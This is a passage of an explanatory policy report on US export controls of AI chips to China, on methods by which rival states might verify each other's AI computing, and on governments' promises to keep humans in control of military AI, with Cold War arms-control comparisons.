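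Few of the chips seem to have reached the approved buyers, so the licence conditions have hardly been tested. In May, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why. TechRadar reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a shortage of orders as China builds its own chips.

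### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells Chinese customers computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China as well.

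A BIS rule published on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Exporters need a licence if they know a foreign data centre will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H200s would exceed the limit. The exporter must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. A data centre that later takes on such a customer needs its own licence. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient has an American parent.

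The rule mostly depends on who the customer is and how much computing the customer gets, rather than on whether a job is civilian or military. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions similarly limited their size without requiring a judgment about their purpose. The exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that suggest videos in an app. For these, BIS has to consider purpose, but the computers that rank videos could be used to train a model at other times.

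The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States. It adds up computing only across linked sites, so a Chinese company might stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres, though it could not combine them for one large training run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal power to do this, because the agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export and had supported a bill to change the law.

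Honest data centres will have to disclose their customers' ownership to suppliers and may lose business. China objects to the whole approach. In VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two governments.

### How far does military-civil fusion reach?

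American officials defend broad restrictions by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the armed forces and the civilian economy. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 began leading a new commission to direct it. In 2020 the US State Department described it as a drive to build the world's most advanced military, partly by diverting foreign technology. If that description is right, a Chinese company's promise of civilian use has little value, because the company could not refuse if the military wanted its chips.

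Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai disputed this picture in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), arguing that American officials often mistook the party's ambitions for results. State-owned arms makers guarded their contracts, private companies struggled to enter the market, and much of the policy copied American practice. Chinese leaders have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in recent years, which could mean that the policy has changed or only that the name had become a liability abroad.

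China's Foreign Ministry says that cooperation between civilian and military industry is normal everywhere. When the Pentagon listed Tencent as a military company in January 2025, Tencent called the listing a mistake and said it was neither a military company nor a supplier to one. Alibaba has also denied being a military company. Such denials are sometimes right. In 2021 an American judge suspended the Pentagon's listing of the phone maker Xiaomi, and the Pentagon then dropped it. The evidence for that listing had included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. In 2025 another judge rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments for listing the drone maker DJI but upheld the listing, partly because DJI's products have substantial military uses.

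### The Chinese army's purchase records

The Chinese armed forces advertise many of their purchases online, and outside researchers have used the notices to study what they buy. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found 343 contracts for AI equipment among 66,207 procurement records from April to November 2020. They then traced the suppliers through company registers. Only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers appeared on American export-control or sanctions lists. In a follow-up study, *Silicon Twist*, the researchers could identify 97 individual AI chips in the records, nearly all of them designed by American companies.

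*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a larger CSET study by Cole McFaul and colleagues, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were young.

These findings are evidence against the view that fusion exists mainly on paper, since private companies are clearly selling AI to the armed forces. They give much less support to the claim that every Chinese company does so. The 1,560 winners are a small part of China's technology industry, and winning a contract to supply translation software does not show that a company let the army use its imported chips. The records identify suppliers with military customers, the kind of tie the data-centre programme used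 to forbid, but they seldom show that a company broke a promise about a particular chip.

Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese state bodies had continued to buy restricted Nvidia chips in small numbers. One tender showed that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university under US sanctions for its military work, had bought six A100 chips to train a model. Nvidia has said that it cannot track individual resales, and that small quantities of old chips pose no security concern.

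These notices leave out much of the system. The armed forces keep secret purchases out of public databases, and a public contract may not name the subcontractors. Notices show what a unit ordered, but not whether it arrived or how anyone used it. An army that borrows computing time from a university may buy nothing. Since the most sensitive work is also the most likely to be secret, a company's absence from the records doesn't prove that it does no military work. The records could also disappear, because Chinese officials know that foreigners read them and can remove them from public view.

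### The same question from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing can make the American argument about American companies. If China had required suppliers to have no research agreements with a foreign military, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic could not have met that condition because of their Pentagon contracts. OpenAI may keep its commercial models separate from its military ones, but China has no more access to OpenAI's data centres to check this than the United States has to Alibaba's.

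China also has to check promises of civilian use. In December 2024 it banned exports to American military users of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its officials ask foreign buyers of rare-earth magnets to state how they will use them, because the same materials go into electric cars and guided missiles. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that China was planning its own "validated end-user" system for rare earths, which would speed up sales to civilian buyers and exclude companies with ties to the US military. Many American manufacturers sell to both civilian and military customers, and to reassure China they would have to disclose their supply chains to a government that their military customers regard as a rival.

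### Llama and published weights

Chip exporters at least have a buyer and an invoice, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, had neither when it published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. The licence forbade "military, warfare" and espionage uses. People had to accept its terms to get the official files, but they could also get a copy from someone else.

In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper that six Chinese researchers had published that June. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese armed forces' leading research body. They had further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on military material to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions about operations. Another paper, by two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to work on strategies for jamming enemy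 electronics.

Meta said that any such use was unauthorised and broke its terms. It also said the role of one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. The papers partly support the second point. The ChatBIT researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, and there was no evidence that any army unit had adopted the tool. By 2025 Reuters was finding military tenders that mentioned the Chinese model DeepSeek, so the army had domestic alternatives.

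The case is less reassuring as a test of verification. Outsiders learned of the breach because the researchers published their work. If they had not published, Meta would have had no user requests to review, no account to close and no way to take back the weights. An expert who can query a suspect model may find signs that it was built from Llama, but a military can keep its models on a closed network that outside experts can't access.

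Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its military ban that let American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, use Llama. Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to several other allies and NATO. The ban still applied to the Chinese armed forces, but Meta had no new way to enforce it.

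## What can rival states verify about each other's AI computing?

American export officers can count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Chinese officials know even less about data centres in the United States. If the two governments agreed to limit large AI projects, each would have to show the other what its chips were doing without handing over its models.

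Baker and colleagues set out how they might do this for very large projects. Each state would declare its large clusters of AI chips, along with the models, data and code that ran on them. Such a declaration can mislead in four ways:

- It describes a job falsely, for example by calling a language model a weather model.
- It describes a job truthfully, but the job breaks the rules and the state hopes nobody will notice.
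- It leaves out a job that ran in a declared data centre.
- It leaves out a whole cluster.

A verifier has to guard against all four, because a state that cheats will choose whichever is least likely to be caught. Suppose inspectors would expose nine in ten false job descriptions but find only one in five hidden clusters. A state that wanted to cheat would then hide a cluster, and inspectors would catch it only one time in five.

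### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six "layers". A fully developed layer could in principle guard against all four problems by itself, with the other layers as backup.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Sign a record of what each chip ran | Some versions are on sale, but a state could probably break them |
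| Network taps | Copy some of the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Measure power use and other signals to see whether declared work explains them | Methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe, private way to report a breach | Could start soon, with unknown results |
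| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon, with unknown results |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but hard for other countries to confirm |

Chips with built-in security would give the clearest view of a rival's computing, because with any other method inspectors must infer it from outside. But these chips have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this kind. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that states could begin with other methods and add secure chips later.

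Verification methods that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on its GPT-4 model, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini, so a government that trained such a model in secret would have to trust many people with the secret. Running an existing model for a military unit takes far fewer people, and the number needed to build a new model may also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

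The six layers are also less independent than they look, because a government that confined the work to 20 carefully chosen people would weaken the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the search for human sources at once.

### Recomputing part of a training run

Training a model takes many small steps, and developers normally save copies of its weights along the way. A verifier can use these copies to check a declared training run without repeating all of it.

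Suppose the saved copies divide a run into 1,000 segments. The developer first gives the verifier a hash of each copy and each batch of training data. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. It reveals practically nothing about the contents, but any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the developer can't swap files later. The verifier then picks segments at random. For each one, a computer that both sides trust loads the weights from the start of the segment, trains them on the declared data and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two may differ slightly, because chips round their calculations and do not always add numbers in the same order.

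If the developer falsified 50 of the 1,000 segments, a check of 60 would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time:

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The check would take only 6 per cent as much computing as the original run, but it would also have only a 6 per cent chance of finding a single falsified segment. Sampling is therefore a good way to confirm that a large project was broadly what the developer said it was, but it would probably miss a small addition of military data. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fake results without computing them, which verifiers would need further tests to catch.

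The two sides must also agree on which computer to use, because the verifier has no reason to trust the developer's machines and the developer won't send its weights to machines the verifier controls. Baker and colleagues propose a small shared cluster. The verifier would supply and guard the chips, while the developer would control the room around them and everything that left it, perhaps using a metal cage to block radio signals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such a shared facility "a tall order".

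### Getting an answer without seeing the model

A verifier may also want to test whether a model can, for example, help design a weapon. The developer wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the verifier wants to keep the test questions secret so that nobody can prepare the model for them.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, is meant to allow both. Each side encrypts its material so that only one program, which both sides have read, can unlock it. The chip runs that program and signs the result to show where it came from. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group.

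If the program can output only "pass" or "fail", each test gives the verifier one bit of information. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could copy it from these results. But a series of well-chosen tests can still reveal a secret, so the developer would also want a say in which tests the verifier runs.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more ambitious design, in which a small "guarantee processor" sits beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could sign a statement that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without disclosing anything else about the run. It could also stop the chip from running a forbidden job.

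Rivals would first have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply one for the same device, which would lock itself if the two gave different results. Inspectors could also take apart one finished device in every 1,000. If a factory had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would rise above 99 per cent. However, a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

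*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes another design, which needs no processor that both sides trust. A gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world would hash everything that went in or out and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator could confirm that the verifier received nothing but hashes.

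Later, the verifier would pick some hashes, and the operator would have to produce the original data for them in a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handled. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

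So far this is a design, and it depends on guards to make sure that no other cable or radio link exists. It would not stop an undeclared job from running, but it aims to prevent the results from leaving the building unrecorded. That could still be useful, because an army can't use a target list that stays inside.

### Accounting for a month of computing

Recomputation can confirm the jobs on a list, but the verifier also needs to know whether the list is complete. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the declared work with how much the chips could have done.

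Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this maximum. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so in that time the data centre does

$$10{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations}$$

If the declared jobs add up to 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 8 per cent of the total is unexplained, which is as much work as 840 of the chips would do in a month.

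There may be an innocent explanation. If the chips achieved 37 per cent of their maximum, the declared jobs would account for nearly all of the computing. If they achieved 45 per cent, almost 19 per cent would be unexplained. The verifier can count the chips exactly and still be far off, because the result depends heavily on the estimate of that percentage. Power readings can improve the estimate, since a busy chip draws more current than an idle one. But measurement error limits how small a diversion anyone can detect, as it does in plutonium accounting.

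The unexplained 8 per cent is a lot of computing for military AI. As a rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to process one token (a word or part of a word). The unexplained computing would be enough for such a model to process about two billion requests of 2,000 tokens each.

Adapting a model takes far less computing than training it from scratch. Training the same model further on 100 million tokens of military text would need about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or less than 0.001 per cent of the data centre's monthly total. In principle, 100 of its chips could finish in 25 minutes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sensors outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. A ban on a particular military use may be unable to tolerate such a share.

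The accounts also cover only chips the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart would look for hidden clusters by tracking chips from the few factories that make them, because developers are getting better at spreading a training run over many small sites.

Inspectors can also use sampling to check for missing chips. If a country has registered a million chips and 1 per cent of them have disappeared, an inspector who asks to see 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But chips also break and get lost. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could use these ordinary losses to hide the diversion of chips to a secret site, so the verifier needs to know how many losses are normal. Chips that companies sold before tracking began are even harder to find.

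### Tests published in 2026

Some of these methods now have experimental results. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson trained a detector only on permitted activity, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and it flagged anything that looked different.

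The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. In a separate test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within a few seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier might ignore isolated alarms and look for simultaneous alarms from hundreds of chips, which a large training run should produce. An experiment on one chip can't show how well this would work.

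The detector also relied on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the detector treated idling as suspicious and raised the alarm almost constantly, which a verifier would soon notice. When the recording included some training, the detector could miss hidden training with no sign of failure. A verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. The experiment used a very small model by current standards, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adapted.

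Kimpson summarises two other experiments from 2026 that trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp's software recognised training from a chip's current with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98 per cent using readings from nine types of chip. Both did worse against some unfamiliar disguises. Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

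These results make sensors look more promising than they did in 2025, at least for finding hidden training. Sensors help much less with detecting military use, because an army that sends requests to a finished model creates the kind of workload Kimpson's detector was trained to accept.

### How soon could states use these methods?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, by installing simple monitoring hardware in data centres and building a shared facility for confidential checks. The report rates the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and only "limited" after the same five years, partly because weapons move around and partly because armed forces will not want outsiders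 to examine them.

They are optimistic about data centres even though they chose pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the number of chips required. They also assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

Scher and Thiergart think that most of the technical methods need years of research, but that engineers could probably design and test one version of the guarantee processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Until then, they would rely on inspectors, who could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections are feasible now, but notes that they need a lot of staff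 and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a physical limit that would need only small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors could group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and a very slow one to the outside. Text answers are small enough to pass through the slow connection, but training a large model across several sets would require the chips to exchange huge updates. For a model with 100 billion weights, a single uncompressed update might take up 200 gigabytes.

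The three reports agree that verification is achievable if governments want it badly enough, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the one by Baker and colleagues. Aaron Scher and Onni Aarne also contributed to the Oxford report. The reports' timetables are estimates for systems nobody has yet built at full scale.

### What complete accounts leave out

Even if inspectors found every chip, the accounts balanced and every recomputed sample matched, they might still be unable to tell whether the computing served a military purpose. For example, one of the confirmed jobs could be a general-purpose model that answered a billion requests. One of those requests could ask how many people were likely to be in a certain building at seven in the evening, which could be useful for either military or civilian planning.

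The same question to a model could help a fire service plan an evacuation, a health ministry decide where to put a clinic, or an army choose when to strike. The model does the same calculation in each case, so rerunning it would confirm that the model gave that answer but would not show what the answer was for.

Aarne and Petrie make the same point about a model that searches software for security flaws, which could help the owner of a computer system or someone trying to break into it.

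Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules that their methods might verify, such as a restriction on large models specialised for military purposes. A treaty could define these models by their training data, such as data about weapons. Software in a shared facility could search the training data without showing it to the verifier. This might expose a large model built for targeting, but it wouldn't expose a general model that an army used for targeting. Baker and colleagues also note that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

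The software could search users' requests too, but like the AI companies' classifiers, it would rarely reveal what a request was for. Armed forces would also have to give a foreign-approved program access to their requests, which are among the records they most want to protect.

States that want to separate civilian from military computing would therefore need a boundary that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's intentions. They could draw it around buildings, chips or an amount of computing. To compare these options, imagine a country with a million AI chips, of which its armed forces openly use 100,000.

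### Exempting military sites

A country could list its military data centres, keep inspectors out of them and open the rest to verification. India's separation plan did much the same for nuclear reactors. Aarne and Petrie suggest a narrower version for dangerous biological data, in which civilian chips would block training on the data and that work would move to controlled facilities.

This protects military secrets well, since the armed forces reveal little more than where their data centres are. Those locations could still help an enemy choose targets, though Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Civilian companies would bear more of the burden, because inspectors would check their work but not the military's.

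Small accounting errors become serious when the civilian sector is much larger than the military one. If inspectors cannot explain 8 per cent of the work done by the 900,000 civilian chips, they cannot account for the equivalent of 72,000 chips. The armed forces could be using civilian sites to increase their computing by nearly three-quarters, and the accounts would not show it.

Shared data centres are harder to deal with, because a commercial cloud may serve a hospital and an army on the same day. If the government lists every such site as military, the exempt sector will grow until inspectors have little left to check. If it bans shared sites, the armed forces lose access to cheap commercial computing. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can. The US Air Force is doing the opposite by leasing land on its bases to data-centre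 companies.

Models can be moved much faster than chips, which cameras can record leaving a site. A company could train a model in a fully inspected civilian data centre and send a copy to an exempt military site the same day. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would stop a model's weights from moving to any unapproved device, which could prevent such transfers if the security held. But a government would be unlikely to accept these chips if they kept the country's best models from its own armed forces.

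Exempt sites could also give limited assurances. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data centre with no outside connections could release only short, signed statements that it had complied with a rule. An army might find this more acceptable than an inspection. The rule would have to be one that a chip could check, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

### Making civilian chips refuse military work

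A guarantee processor could block forbidden work instead of reporting it. Every civilian chip would have one, and the armed forces would keep their 100,000 unrestricted chips.

Aarne and Petrie think such a processor might detect some kinds of dangerous biological data. It could also block unauthorised large training runs, or run only approved models with safeguards built in. They doubt it could detect military work in general. A chip would have difficulty detecting that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

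If a rule is simple enough, the chip can enforce it without revealing what it is running. This approach also suits shared data centres, because the restriction applies to every customer. And the restriction would still hold if a government suddenly decided to break the agreement. Even if the government seized every civilian chip in the country, it could not use them for the forbidden jobs and would need time to make or buy unrestricted ones.

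The same feature would worry the country that bought the chips, because someone must be able to update the rules, and whoever controls the updates might be able to disable a rival's hospitals and banks as well as its weapons laboratories. Aarne and Petrie would require all the member states, or a large majority, to approve each update. They also worry that one state might secretly find a flaw that unlocks many chips at once, leaving it the only country not bound by the rules. Older chips without a guarantee processor would need separate tracking.

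All this effort would guard against only a short list of recognisable computing jobs. The list would not include planning supply routes, summarising intercepted messages or ranking targets, because these look too much like ordinary office work.

### Capping military computing

A limit on the amount of computing would avoid the question of its purpose, as the superpowers did for nuclear explosions by setting one limit for both weapons tests and peaceful uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests restricting compute only for military AI systems, so that civilian research could continue freely. The paper offers this as an idea to investigate and proposes no figure. The idea rests on the hypothesis that more compute raises risk more predictably in military systems than in AI generally, which Fujimoto and Benz want other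 researchers to test.

The hypothesis may hold for large models that help plan a war. It is less convincing for autonomous weapons, because a drone that picks its own targets can run on a small chip, which a cap on data centres would not restrict.

The armed forces would need to give a verifier only one total, but the verifier would have to confirm it by counting chips at military sites, some of which are secret. Fujimoto and Benz accept that persuading the leading military powers to be more open currently looks impossible. A government might also consider the total itself secret, since a rival would learn from it how much analysis the armed forces could do in a crisis.

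Data centres shared by civilian and military users create another problem. If the armed forces rent 50,000 civilian chips for six hours a day, the treaty has to specify whether this counts as 50,000 chips, 12,500 (the daily average) or none. Counting the average would let the armed forces use all 50,000 when they needed them most. Counting the full 50,000 would discourage them from renting. Either way, verifiers would need the cloud companies' customer records, which might name only a contractor renting on the armed forces' behalf.

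The biggest weakness of a cap on military computing is how quickly a state could convert civilian chips to military use. Suppose a treaty limits the military to the 100,000 chips it already has. In a crisis, the government could order cloud companies to give the military a tenth of their capacity. The military would gain 90,000 chips, perhaps within hours, and almost double its computing power before inspectors could report a breach.

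A cap on all chips, civilian and military, would at least limit how many the army could take over. Aarne and Petrie think states could verify such a cap by tracking the supply of chips, without any special processors. But a limit meant for the armed forces would then also apply to hospitals, universities and businesses.

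## Can anyone check that humans keep control of military AI?

Governments that worry about drones choosing their own targets have mostly promised that a human will stay in control, rather than making promises about computing. To check this, an outsider has to find out what a person did, or could have done, in the moments before an attack.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The clearest and narrowest of these promises is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial notes that the official Chinese summary echoed the White House's wording, so both governments are on record. But a president who launched nuclear weapons because software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept the promise. War on the Rocks (2026), an American magazine on military affairs, warns that AI could distort a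 country's view of a nuclear threat in this way, even if no machine ever controls the weapons.

The two governments' accounts have matched less well since then. They agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and formalized the talks at a summit in Washington that September. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese release, printed in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), listed the same two items but used the term AI. It added that the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. A separate Chinese account of the summit said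 that AI "must be kept under human control".

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of their understanding in one television interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that they should be involved in launching any "major military operation". No written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese version, Xi says in general terms that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits but had not discussed definitions, as 張 (2026) reports in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI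 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Much the same |
| **September 2026** | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI, a channel for incidents, and a general statement that AI must stay under human control |
| **November 2026** | A human takes part in "any military decisions", or in "major" operations | AI should always stay under human control |

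Bessent's two versions of the promise would need very different evidence. If the promise covers major operations, a war cabinet can keep it by approving a campaign of 5,000 strikes, even if software then picks every target. A government could hardly break this version without letting a computer start a war. If the promise covers any military decision, an outsider needs to know what happened before each strike.

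China also made a broader statement in March 2026, when its defence ministry said that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control", according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. The ministry was criticising American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, but its words apply to Chinese weapons too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make.

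### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Many countries have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for over a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that these weapons are defined by what they do once activated, not by how they look. The definition covers some weapons that contain no AI and excludes a drone whose pilot makes the decisions remotely.

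An expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference met in November 2026. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and other campaigners called on the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

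Most countries at the conference wanted binding rules, and 163 had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the conference's 128 parties decide by consensus. *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that draws on The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and the United States would not commit to a binding treaty. It adds that China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, while Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement.

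Countries that want a treaty could write one outside the Geneva talks, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and their autonomous weapons would most need checking. The public dispute in Geneva was about whether an agreement should be legally binding, but even a binding protocol would need somebody to verify whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

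### What the Pentagon requires of itself

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, so an officer may launch a weapon that finds and strikes its own targets if the weapon has passed the required reviews and the officer uses it within the rules.

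Under the 2023 version, senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. A weapon should finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or request instructions. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

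Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general could ask to check the signed approvals and test reports that the directive requires. But the directive doesn't oblige the Pentagon to publish them, and what it counts as "appropriate" depends on the circumstances. A Chinese analyst who obtained the whole file might still not know whether an operator had thirty minutes or three seconds to think.

### Making a function visible

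Cold War negotiators often had to limit weapons that looked the same as permitted ones. They usually searched for a visible sign of the forbidden function, and sometimes agreed to create one.

SALT II, the US–Soviet treaty of 1979, limited the number of aircraft carrying long-range cruise missiles. Satellite images could be used to count bombers but did not easily show which ones carried these missiles. The treaty therefore called for "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can do a particular job. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers built on a bomber's airframe and promised to alter them so that the Americans could see they were unable to work as bombers. The United States added a rounded fairing at the wing root of its B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles. The fairing was weaker evidence because it only labelled the bomber,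 which could have carried the missiles without it. SALT II never entered into force, though both countries said they would respect its limits and broadly did so until 1986.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Both travelled in sealed canisters, and the Soviet Union moved SS-25s into former SS-20 bases. American inspectors could tell the two apart because the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads, the SS-25 carried one, and plutonium gives off neutrons by itself. They could hold detectors along a canister and compare the neutron pattern with reference measurements from known missiles, without opening the canister or seeing how the warhead worked.

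A large radar that warns of a missile attack may also be able to guide the interceptors that shoot the missiles down, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to restrict such defences. Photographs could not show a radar's purpose, so the treaty's rule concerned where it stood and which way it faced. A radar on the edge of the country, looking outward, would be badly placed to guide a defence of the interior. Satellite pictures were enough to show that the radar near Krasnoyarsk was roughly 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia.

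The Soviet Union could still defend the radar until October 1989, because the treaty's exception for space-tracking radars depended on a radar's purpose. The Soviet Union, in turn, complained that new American radars in Greenland and England were not on the edge of the United States, and the American government replied that it was modernising old radars that the treaty allowed.

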